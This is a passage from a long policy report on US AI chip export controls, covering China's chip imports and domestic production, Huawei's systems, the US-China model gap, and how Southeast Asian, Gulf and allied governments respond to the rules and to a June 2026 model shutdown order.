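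The timing of Beijing's decisions on chip imports gives little sign that it is using them to bargain. Semafor's *China approves first batch of Nvidia H200 chip imports* (2026) took the January approvals as a sign of better relations before a planned visit by Trump. But few chips moved when Trump came to Beijing in May, and Beijing eased its limits in July, between summits. In early November, with another summit two weeks away, it was still holding 600,000 chips at the border. A government using the chips to bargain would also need to say what it wanted in return for letting them in, and Beijing has not done so in public. The rare earth rules are a much clearer case of bargaining, because Beijing suspended them within weeks as part of a deal.

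The best explanation for the import limits is therefore that Beijing wants to protect its chip industry because it fears a cutoff. Two developments could test this. If Congress passes the Chip Security Act and Beijing then stops even small purchases of chips that carry trackers, concern about surveillance probably mattered more than it now appears. If Washington offers Blackwell chips and Beijing suddenly releases the H200s held in Hong Kong, Beijing was probably using the limits to bargain all along.

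## How have Chinese companies adapted, and have the controls held them back?

Chinese companies have stockpiled American chips, rented them abroad, found ways to train models with less computation, joined many weaker chips into large systems and moved part of their work to Chinese hardware. They are still very short of computing power. Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Yet the best Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones, so the shortage has limited how much AI China can run more than it has limited the quality of its best models.

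### Chip buyers and chip sellers

Beijing's limits on imported chips help Huawei and Cambricon, which design AI chips, and hurt DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, which train models or rent out computing power.

Chinese buyers have been fairly open about how the controls affect them. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told an interviewer in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Alibaba canceled a plan to spin off its cloud business in November 2023, blaming uncertainty caused by the American chip controls. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, sounded calmer in May 2025, saying the company had enough high-end chips to train several more generations of models. Six months later Tencent lowered its investment plans because it couldn't get enough chips, though by then Beijing was blocking the H20 as well.

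Huawei, which wants Chinese companies to buy its chips, is more optimistic. Its founder, Ren Zhengfei, told the *People's Daily* in 2025 that there was "no need to worry" about the restrictions, because Huawei could match foreign products by bundling its chips together. TechCentral contrasts his confidence with the billions that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had spent stockpiling Nvidia chips. Another Huawei executive said that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American curbs, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*.

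Chinese companies' purchases are better evidence of what they want than speeches are. They ordered more than two million of Nvidia's H200 chips when Washington offered them. But they are also preparing to do without Nvidia. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) reports that ByteDance has signed a $7 billion supply agreement with CXMT, China's largest maker of memory chips. Alibaba and the search company Baidu now design their own AI chips, so they have interests as chip designers as well as customers.

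### Making the most of scarce chips

The simplest adaptation was to buy early. High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, had about 10,000 A100s before the first controls, and Chinese companies could buy A800s and H800s for another year. Huawei stockpiled parts, buying about $500 million worth of chip dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through another company, Sophgo, and building up 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, calculate that this was enough memory for 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. But stockpiles run out, and stockpiled chips fall behind newer ones. A B200 has seven times the total processing performance (TPP) of an A100.

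Companies also rented chips abroad and hurried to rent more when they expected the November rule. Reuters reported on November 12 that some had contacted foreign data centers to reserve capacity and that a major Chinese cloud provider was discussing whether to do the same. Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) notes that the story relied on three unnamed people.

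Developers could also train models that need less arithmetic. A common approximation of the work involved is:

operations ≈ 6 × weights used per token × tokens of training text

Much of a "mixture-of-experts" model consists of many small networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. LongCat 2.0, a model from the food delivery company Meituan, has 1.6 trillion weights but uses about 48 billion for each token. Meituan trained it on 35 trillion tokens, which comes to about 10^25 operations. If every token had passed through all the weights, training would have taken 33 times as many operations.

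DeepSeek combined this design with 8-bit arithmetic and careful scheduling of traffic between chips. It trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on only 2,048 H800s. The reasoning model it built on V3 drew so much attention that DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT within a week, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Training this efficiently is a real achievement, but Chinese companies are still at a disadvantage because American developers can use the same methods on far more chips.

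### 384 weaker chips against 72 stronger ones

Huawei compensates for its weak chips mainly by connecting more of them. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* argues that the US government, in its October 2022 rule, underestimated how far a developer could get with large numbers of weaker chips, even if the method is wasteful.

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks so that they work almost as one machine. Nvidia's comparable product, the GB200 NVL72, links 72 Blackwell chips in a single rack. The figures below follow the comparison by Patel and colleagues, with totals worked out from the specifications of the single chips:

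| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Huawei's multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| 16-bit operations per second (quadrillions) | 300 | 180 | 1.7 |
| Memory (terabytes) | 49 | 14 | 3.6 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 1,229 | 576 | 2.1 |
| Electricity | – | – | 4.1 |

One Huawei chip does about a third of the work of one Nvidia chip. Huawei's system compensates by using five times as many chips. It does 1.7 times as much arithmetic as Nvidia's system but draws 4.1 times as much power. That is about 2.5 times as much electricity for each operation, so matching 100 megawatts of Nvidia racks would take about 250 megawatts of Huawei's.

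China can supply the extra power more easily than most countries because since 2011 it has added as much generating capacity as the whole US grid has. Cunningham estimates that the newer Ascend 950DT uses about as much energy to generate a token as Nvidia's GB300, an upgraded Blackwell, and roughly a third as much as the 910C.

Larger systems are harder to build. In Nvidia's rack, every chip can send data to every other at full speed. Huawei managed this with 384 chips, but it can't with the 8,192 in the system it plans to ship at the end of 2026. Distant chips in that system will have to share links that may be congested. The system's performance will depend on whether Huawei's software can keep the heaviest traffic between neighboring chips. Epoch AI notes that Huawei hasn't published the measurements needed to judge this.

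The CloudMatrix also relied more on foreign parts than it appeared to. Most of the 910C's processor dies came from TSMC, and its memory came from South Korea. The system showed that Huawei's engineers could make good use of smuggled and stockpiled parts, but not that they could replace them.

### What Chinese chips can and can't do yet

Chinese chips are much better at running models (inference) than at training them. Huawei's chips lag less in memory bandwidth, which matters most for inference, than in raw arithmetic. Training also ties thousands of chips together, so a single slow or broken machine can hold up the rest.

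Liang reportedly told investors in a private session, whose transcript leaked in July 2026, that DeepSeek had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwells. Cunningham finds this four-to-one ratio reasonable for inference, but puts Nvidia's advantage in training at eight or ten to one. He estimates that DeepSeek's Huawei chips could handle most or all of its customers' current requests and much of the later stage of training. That would be a big change from September 2025, when SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reported that DeepSeek still produced most of its output on Western hardware.

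Chinese companies have had more trouble using domestic chips for the main stage of training. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Part of the problem was CANN, Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA software. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, badly documented and full of bugs, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years.

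DeepSeek designed its V4 model, previewed in April 2026, to run on Huawei's chips. Reuters reported that DeepSeek also used some Huawei chips to train it, but neither company said for which stage of training. According to *Part 2* in the newsletter aiproem, V4 is valuable to Huawei mainly as a test case for improving CANN, its AI chip software, and doesn't prove that Huawei can replace Nvidia in frontier training.

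Meituan's LongCat is stronger evidence. Meituan says it trained the model on more than 50,000 Chinese chips without ever going back to an earlier saved version. Cunningham estimates that the final run took about 33 days, assuming the chips achieved 30 percent of their peak speed, as Huawei reported for an earlier model. The account is technically plausible, but Meituan hasn't disclosed how long the run took or how often machines failed. LongCat also performs like a small American model, well below the frontier.

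Cunningham also considers a stronger model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, which came close to the American frontier in July. If Moonshot used as much text as Meituan did, training K3 probably took about 2.4 × 10^25 operations, a quarter of the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold of 10^26. A cluster of 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could do the final run in about 49 days, compared with about five for the same number of GB300s. But the final run may be a fifth or less of the whole project, because a developer also has to test designs and train smaller versions. So China could probably build such a model entirely on its own chips, but much more slowly, and the developer would need priority access to a large part of the country's supply.

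### How many chips can China make?

In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated Huawei's chip output by adding up the memory Huawei could get from each source. The estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million chips, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2025 figure is four times the maximum that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave Congress that year, perhaps because he left out chips with dies from TSMC. By computing speed, Huawei's 2026 output equals about 880,000 Nvidia H100s, while Nvidia's 5.9 million chips equal 23 million.

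Foreign parts account for a good deal of Huawei's total:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled foreign HBM |

The chips with foreign HBM make up a third of the units and more than two-fifths of the computing power. Epoch AI calls its smuggling figures highly speculative, but it expects the legal stockpile to run out this year. After that, Huawei will have to rely on smugglers and on CXMT, which is only beginning to produce HBM in quantity. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese plants could supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 percent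 of Nvidia's.

The other bottleneck is the processor die. The United States and its allies keep China from getting the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, therefore fits about half as many transistors into a square millimeter as TSMC does. Huawei could make up for this with larger dies, but a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. If 70 percent of Huawei's 137-square-millimeter phone chips work, the same density of defects would leave only 12 percent of 800-square-millimeter dies usable.

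Huawei's latest design reflects its manufacturing constraints. The 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimeters each. For the 950, which depends much more on SMIC, Huawei cut them to about 400, a 40 percent reduction that a chip designer wouldn't normally make to its flagship unless it had to. At the defect rate in that example, the smaller size would raise the share of good dies from roughly 18 to 35 percent. But a 950 counts as only half an H100 in Epoch AI's conversion, while the 910C counts as about four-fifths. The comparison slightly understates the 950, which handles low-precision formats that the 910C lacks.

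Estimates of Chinese production differ partly because analysts treat foreign parts differently. The Washington think tank IFP calculated that the January rule could let up to a million H200-class chips into China, about four times what the country could manufacture in 2026, which implies domestic output of about 250,000 H100-equivalents. Other Chinese designers add to Huawei's total. Cambricon, for example, shipped an estimated 142,000 chips in 2025, but developers can't easily combine chips from different makers in one training run.

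### China's share of the world's computing power

Epoch AI used customs records and production data to estimate where the world's AI chips have gone since 2022. About 72 percent of the computing power ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips made in China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* counts by owner and finds that Chinese companies held just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, a share that had fallen over time. The second estimate excludes smuggled chips. If those are a third of China's total, its share would be about 7.5 percent.

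Older estimates were higher. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites one of roughly 15 percent, along with an official Chinese total for June 2025 equivalent to about 800,000 H100s. None of these figures includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, so they understate what China's developers can use. Still, by all of these estimates, the United States has at least four or five times as much computing power as China, and probably more by now.

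American computing power is also more concentrated, which matters for training large models. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) used satellite images, cooling equipment and company disclosures to estimate that a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia holds the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s, or 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee.

### How many months behind are the models?

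The gap between Chinese and American models is much smaller. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index and measures how long Chinese models took to match American scores on it. Since 2023 they have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Every model at the frontier during that time was American.

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index went further, calling the performance gap "effectively closed" and putting the American lead in March at 2.7 percent, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026). The two findings are closer than they sound, because a small difference in score can take months to make up. In the first months of 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by eight points on Epoch AI's index, which Epoch AI found amounted to four months. Eight points is about 5 percent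 of 152, the top score in December 2025. Many of the leading open models are Chinese, so the Chinese gap this year may be near the low end of its range.

Even a gap measured in months depends on how it is defined. Suppose a Chinese model released in July scores 150, and American models scored 148 in January and 153 in April. The Chinese model is six months behind the January model, which it beats, or three months behind the April model, which it doesn't match. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers to fit a smooth line through each country's scores and compare the lines. This avoids the problem but assumes that progress is smooth.

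None of these measures shows how the controls limit the number of people a company can serve. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. Low prices in China explain part of that, but a company that lacks chips also has to turn customers away or give them smaller models.

### The first weeks of the November rule

BIS's remote access rule threatened one of the main ways Chinese developers had made up for the chip shortage at home. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), published by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, cites a Chosun Biz report that Nvidia has told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro have reportedly told customers there that they can't deliver servers already on order. Data center operators with Chinese tenants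 are trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks have paused related loans.

SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or canceled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of the firm's research. That would rent about 240,000 H100s for three years at $2 an hour each. But the delayed business may come back once BIS grants licenses, and some of it may belong to local customers whose servers are also waiting for licenses.

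SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese developers may now train models at home and run inference abroad. This would fit the rule, which is weaker on inference, but Chinese chips are worst at training. The plan makes more sense if developers can reserve their Nvidia chips in China for training, so it would increase the pressure on Beijing to release the H200s in Hong Kong.

### Do the controls slow China down or speed it up?

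In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argues that the controls work and should stay. The production figures support him. The controls limit access to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and lithography equipment, the two inputs Huawei finds hardest to replace.

A rough calculation suggests how much computing power the controls deny China. Before BIS tightened its rules in October 2023, China and a few other restricted destinations accounted for 20 to 25 percent of Nvidia's data-center revenue. If China still bought a fifth of Nvidia's output, it would receive the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s in 2026, about five times what Huawei will make. That estimate is probably too high, because Chinese companies have less to spend than American ones. Private investment in AI last year was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to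 The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). But even half the estimated number of chips would be well over twice Huawei's output.

Those who think the controls speed up self-reliance can point to how fast Chinese suppliers are growing. The consultancy Futurum's *Escape Velocity* puts Huawei's quarterly revenue from AI chips at $340 million in the third quarter of 2023 and $4.73 billion at the end of 2025. Shares in the memory chipmaker CXMT rose nearly 500 percent on their first day of trading. The controls also lead demanding customers to buy from Huawei. Nvidia improved its CUDA software for years by fixing problems that leading developers found, and Epoch AI thinks Chinese developers could now help Huawei improve its equivalent, CANN, in the same way, though it says the process has barely begun.

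The controls don't fully explain the growth of China's AI chip industry. China set up its chip investment fund in 2014, and Huawei released CANN, the software for its AI chips, in 2018, four years before the AI chip controls. Demand for AI chips has also soared worldwide. But Alibaba and ByteDance probably wouldn't have put up with Huawei's software if they could have bought all the Nvidia Blackwell chips they wanted.

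Both sides can be right because they describe different years. Blocking Nvidia's sales to China limits Chinese developers immediately, while the orders that go to Huawei instead help pay for plants and software that will take years to mature. Futurum expects China to become independent in AI processors in 2027 or 2028. Epoch AI thinks that even under optimistic assumptions, Huawei's output in 2030 would be only 12 to 18 percent of what Nvidia will make in 2028. These forecasts conflict less than they seem to, since a country can stop needing foreign chips long before it matches the world's largest producer.

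The argument about self-reliance is stronger against some controls than others. Selling finished chips to China can take orders away from Huawei, whereas selling HBM or lithography machines would help Huawei make more chips. A government could allow chip sales and still withhold the means of making them, which is close to what Washington has done since January. Nvidia's Jensen Huang argues that China already has all the manufacturing capacity it needs. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, replies that this conflicts with Huang's claims that Nvidia's chips are far better and that losing the Chinese market would be a disaster.

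Nobody can observe how China would have developed without the controls, and the controls never worked as written. Chinese companies bought A800s, H800s and H20s legally, rented better chips abroad and got others from smugglers. Nanos and colleagues think that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total reached China. Developers also copied some abilities through distillation. The seven-month gap may mean either that computing power matters less to the best models than Washington assumed, or that Chinese companies got enough of it despite the controls.

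Since 2025, the Chinese government has made the effect of the controls even harder to isolate by refusing chips that the US was willing to sell. If all of the nearly 900,000 chips that BIS approved for China in six months were H200s, they would have about as much computing power as all the chips Huawei will produce in 2026. Much of China's shortage this year therefore results from its own government's choice, although it might not have made that choice if the US had never shown that it could cut off the supply.

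## How do allies and other countries see the controls?

Most governments affected by the controls comply with them, because their data centers run on Nvidia chips and they have no equal substitute. They object mainly to being treated as smuggling risks and to rules that favor American companies. Southeast Asian countries and Brazil now need licenses for chips, while the Gulf states negotiated theirs directly with Washington. A few allies face pressure to restrict their own exports to China. Many countries also rely on American models, which Washington has shown it can withdraw. Some governments are paying for "sovereign AI", but so far this mostly consists of American hardware installed in their own countries.

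### The five countries that need licenses

Singapore responded within a day of BIS releasing the remote access rule in November 2026. Two ministries said they were studying the rule and talking to affected companies and US officials, according to Xinhua's *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls* (2026). *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026) quotes a government statement that the country takes its "international reputation seriously".

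Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that Singapore doesn't enforce other countries' export controls but will act against companies that use Singapore to evade them. It will also help American officials carry out checks, as it did when BIS inspected Megaspeed in June 2025. *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026) reports that Singapore accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's chip revenue in 2025 but used only 1 percent of the chips. Most of the chips sold through Singapore never enter the country, so high sales there are weak evidence of smuggling.

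Singapore complains that cooperation has been one-sided. Its home affairs ministry said the US Justice Department and the FBI had done little to help its investigations despite repeated requests (Ng, 2026, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*). On November 23 BIS moved to put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List. The next day the prime minister said Singapore had asked for information and "not all of it was forthcoming" (Wong, 2026, *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*). American prosecutors may have been protecting their own case, since they announced charges two weeks later, but Singapore can hardly trace chips if the US doesn't share its evidence.

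Malaysia has more to lose. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that the country approved 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion) of data center and cloud projects in the first nine months of 2026, more than a third of all approved investment. An unnamed former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity under contract in Southeast Asia might never be built, though this is one person's guess. He said operators had reserved far more electricity than they needed, partly for Chinese customers, because they expected to profit from locking in the price early.

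Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that data centers should comply with the new US rules, that the rules would give investors "clear direction", and that Malaysia had received no evidence of tenants illegally re-exporting chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Malaysia had already acted on its own in July 2025 by requiring a permit to export or transship advanced American AI chips. But the permit requirement helps only if officials know who has the chips, and often they don't. On December 1, Johari told parliament that Malaysia had asked Washington for a list of Nvidia's importers because it couldn't enforce the rules without knowing who they were, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026).

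The request is reasonable, and it will soon be easier for Washington to grant, because license applications will name the foreign buyers and exempt American-owned buyers are subject to monthly reporting.

Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim took a firmer line the same day. According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026), he accepted a condition that chips American companies make in Malaysia may go only to the United States, but rejected any limit on Chinese companies that want to invest and make chips for their own markets. BIS's rule contains neither condition and controls chips going into Malaysian data centers, so Anwar may have been describing separate trade talks. Malaysia can keep welcoming Chinese investors, but the US government still decides whether their data centers get Nvidia chips.

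Thai officials have been the least worried. The head of the Board of Investment said the rule would not harm Thailand, because its main rivals face the same terms and its biggest digital investors are Google, Microsoft and Amazon, according to Bangkokbiznews' *‘BOI’ มั่นใจสหรัฐคุมส่งออกชิปไม่กระทบไทย ชี้อนุมัติโครงการคุณภาพ* (2026). The central bank also expected a limited effect, with conditions (Thailand Business News' *Bank of Thailand Sees Limited Impact from US AI Chip Curbs* (2026)). Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia do face the same terms, but the Philippines does not, because the rule leaves it out. The presence of American investors is also less reassuring for Thai companies that compete with them. The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) warns that the exemption could give American cloud companies an advantage in Thailand.

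The Thailand Development Research Institute, a think tank, was more worried. It says the rule affects data center projects worth 750 billion baht and sorts the risk into three groups, by dependence on the technology and closeness to Chinese companies (Bangkokbiznews' *'TDRI' ชี้สหรัฐยกระดับคุมส่งออกชิป* (2026)). Nobody seems to know the size of the exposed share precisely enough to plan with. Thailand Business News' *US AI Chip Curbs Test Thailand’s Data Centre Pipeline and Regional Lenders* (2026) puts the China-linked part of Southeast Asia's capacity at 32 to 63 percent.

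Indonesia has already hosted the kind of deal BIS wanted to stop. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that the telecommunications company Indosat had bought about 2,300 Blackwell chips for a data center in Jakarta and that a Shanghai company, INF Tech, would use them. The deal was lawful under the usual reading of the rules at the time. Now, an operator's chip purchases require a license if it supplies Chinese companies with more than about a seventh of the computing power of those chips.

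In Brazil, the complaint is mostly about fairness. Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil*, points out that BIS named no Brazilian company and gave no example of diversion there. A Brazilian company needs a license for chips that an American rival can install in Brazil without one, even though Brazil offers tax breaks to attract data centers. The government said it was assessing the effects, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026). Brazil may also need American licenses for a public supercomputer it is planning, partly to reduce its dependence on foreign computing.

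### The Gulf states' bargain

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia got their chips by negotiating directly with the White House. During Trump's visit in May 2025, the UAE agreed to build a huge data center campus in Abu Dhabi with American companies and to finance data centers in the United States at least as large as its own. That November, the Commerce Department authorized the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements.

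Each authorization covered the equivalent of at least 80,000 H100s, well above the cap that the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have set for an ordinary middle-tier country. The Gulf states therefore gained when private deals replaced the published rule.

Gulf states gave up Chinese suppliers in exchange for access to US chips. G42, an Emirati AI company, sold its stakes in Chinese companies and removed Huawei equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. Malaysia or Brazil could offer similar assurances about Chinese suppliers, but neither can easily match the Gulf states' money.

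### The countries that supply China's chip industry

The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan control things that China needs to make its own chips. Washington wants them to restrict their exports too, because an American ban on a machine achieves little if a Japanese company sells a similar one.

The Dutch government has never allowed ASML, the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, to sell them to China. In 2023 it began requiring licenses for some older models, and it widened the requirement in 2024 and 2025. Japan began requiring licenses for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment in July 2023, without naming China. Both governments described these controls as their own security decisions. They also benefited from them, because BIS exempted equipment shipped from both countries when it extended its foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking tools in December 2024. South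 Korea and Taiwan did not get that exemption.

South Korea has resisted a general policy of this kind because Samsung and SK Hynix run large memory plants in China. In 2025 BIS replaced the companies' standing permission to ship American tools to those plants with yearly approvals. Taiwan went further toward the American position. In June 2025 it put Huawei and SMIC on its own list of restricted buyers, after TSMC had unknowingly made processor dies for Huawei through another customer.

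American decisions can hurt allies that had no part in them. On September 30, 2025, the day after BIS announced its Affiliates Rule, the Dutch government took powers over Nexperia, a chipmaker in Nijmegen whose Chinese parent was on the Entity List. The Dutch minister said he had acted because of bad management and denied American pressure. But court papers later showed that US officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia's Chinese chief executive would probably have to leave if the company wanted an exemption. Beijing then blocked exports from Nexperia's plant in China, and European carmakers ran short of simple chips within weeks. The Dutch suspended their order in November, after BIS had suspended its rule.

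### Access to American models after June

The order that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026 applied to both allies and rivals. An allied government that wants access to a restricted model can appeal to the developer or the White House, but it has almost no legal way to force either to grant it.

The European Union is a good example of the problem because it has the most law on the subject. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can test general-purpose models sold in the EU and demand documents about them, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine companies that refuse. But the Act regulates only models that a company chooses to offer, so it could not have made Anthropic keep Fable 5 running in Paris. Doing so would have exposed the company to criminal penalties in the United States.

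Britain relies on agreements with the developers. Its AI Security Institute has tested American models before release since 2024, and the government signed memorandums with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025. Japan's AI Safety Institute signed one with Anthropic that October. These agreements let officials learn early what a model can do, which helps them warn banks and hospitals, but they don't give banks and hospitals access to the model. Read literally, the June order even covered British government testers, because they are foreigners.

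Ng reports that in October 2026, after the order, Anthropic opened an office in Singapore and signed a memorandum on technical exchanges with the country's AI safety and security institutions. Singapore has also joined Norway and Finland in proposing practical steps on matters such as reporting safety incidents. If developers reported a bypass like the one in June to several governments at once, allies would at least know why a model had become unavailable.

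South Korea experienced exclusion most directly. SK Telecom lost access to an earlier Mythos model after the White House asked Anthropic to remove it. Nobody had refused a license, so Seoul had no decision to appeal. India's exposure is commercial. Anthropic said in 2025 that India was its second-largest market for Claude, so a sudden shutdown there would interrupt the work of many programmers.

### What "sovereign AI" would still have to import

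Sovereign AI means that a country controls the chips, data centers or models it depends on. It became much easier to argue for after the June order, because a foreign official cannot as easily switch off a model that a hospital runs on a computer in its own country.

But no country can make all the parts:

| Part | Main suppliers | What a middle-sized country can do |
|---|---|---|
| Processor designs | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Huawei | Design small or specialized chips |
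| Chip manufacturing | TSMC, Samsung | Usually nothing within ten years |
| Lithography machines | ASML | Import them |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Import it |
| Data centers and power | Local builders, with imported equipment | Build and own them |
| Model weights | Developers of open models | Download them, or train a weaker model |

South Korea makes the memory but buys Nvidia's processors, and the Netherlands makes the lithography machines but buys both memory and processors. Even the United States depends on Taiwan for most of its best chips.

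What governments have actually committed mostly fits the lower half of the table:

- **Brazil** announced a 2.5 billion real plan in August 2026. It includes 1 billion for a supercomputer and more than 1.3 billion for advanced computing and chip development, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo anuncia R$ 2,5 bi para IA* (2026).
- **Britain** spent £225 million on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips that opened in 2025.
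- **India** approved about 104 billion rupees over five years in 2024, much of it to give researchers and start-ups cheap access to imported chips.
- **South Korea** agreed in October 2025 on supplies of more than 260,000 Nvidia chips, about 50,000 of them for public projects.
- **The European Union** announced a €20 billion fund for very large AI data centers in February 2025. This was a target that still needed private investors.
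- **Japan** has promised more than 10 trillion yen for chips and AI by 2030. Part of it goes to Rapidus, a new company that is trying to manufacture advanced chips using IBM's technology and ASML's machines.

Only Japan is spending heavily on the hardest part, making advanced chips, and even its chipmaker Rapidus needs foreign tools. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer, running at 40 percent of its peak speed on 16-bit numbers, would need about a year and a half to perform 10^26 operations, the Diffusion Rule's threshold for controlling model weights. Britain can use it to adapt and run good open models, but not to keep up with American developers.

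The value of this spending depends on which American action a country fears. Chips already in a data center keep working if Washington blocks sales of new ones, and a country can keep running open weights it has downloaded. A public computer with a good open model therefore gives decent protection against another order like the one in June, but little against the November rule, because the country needs new American chips every few years to stay current.

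South Korea has found it hard to be strict about what counts as a "sovereign" model. Its government runs a competition to build a national model from scratch, and in January 2026 it eliminated Naver, the country's largest internet company, partly because Naver's entry used a component from Alibaba's Qwen.

### Have any of them turned to China?

Brazil has come closest. Serpro, the federal government's data-processing company, has finished testing Huawei equipment and is negotiating to install it in government systems, according to *Governo brasileiro negocia uso de chips chineses de inteligência artificial* (Machado da Costa, 2026). The report appeared on December 3, two weeks after the American rule took effect. The rule may have strengthened the case for Huawei, but Brazil was already planning in August to buy one American supercomputer and one Chinese, according to *Lula muda planos e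 deve gastar R$ 2 bi em dois supercomputadores* (Jornal de Brasília, 2026).

Malaysia tried something similar earlier and backed away. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced that the country would install 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips. Her ministry withdrew the remarks about a day later, after a White House adviser seized on them. That month BIS had warned companies that using Ascend chips could itself break American export rules, on the theory that Huawei made them with American technology without permission. A government that buys Ascend chips risks losing access to Nvidia's chips. It may also struggle to get enough Ascend chips, since Huawei can't meet demand in China.

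Chinese open models have spread more easily because they are free and nobody needs a license to download them. AI Singapore, a national research program, built a 2025 version of its language model for Southeast Asia on Alibaba's Qwen, having used American and other models before. Researchers in Abu Dhabi used Qwen for a reasoning model the same year, while their government was negotiating for American chips. Both projects came before the June order, and Qwen's quality explains them well enough. Still, they show that a country can use American chips and Chinese models, which is probably the easiest way for it to gain some independence.
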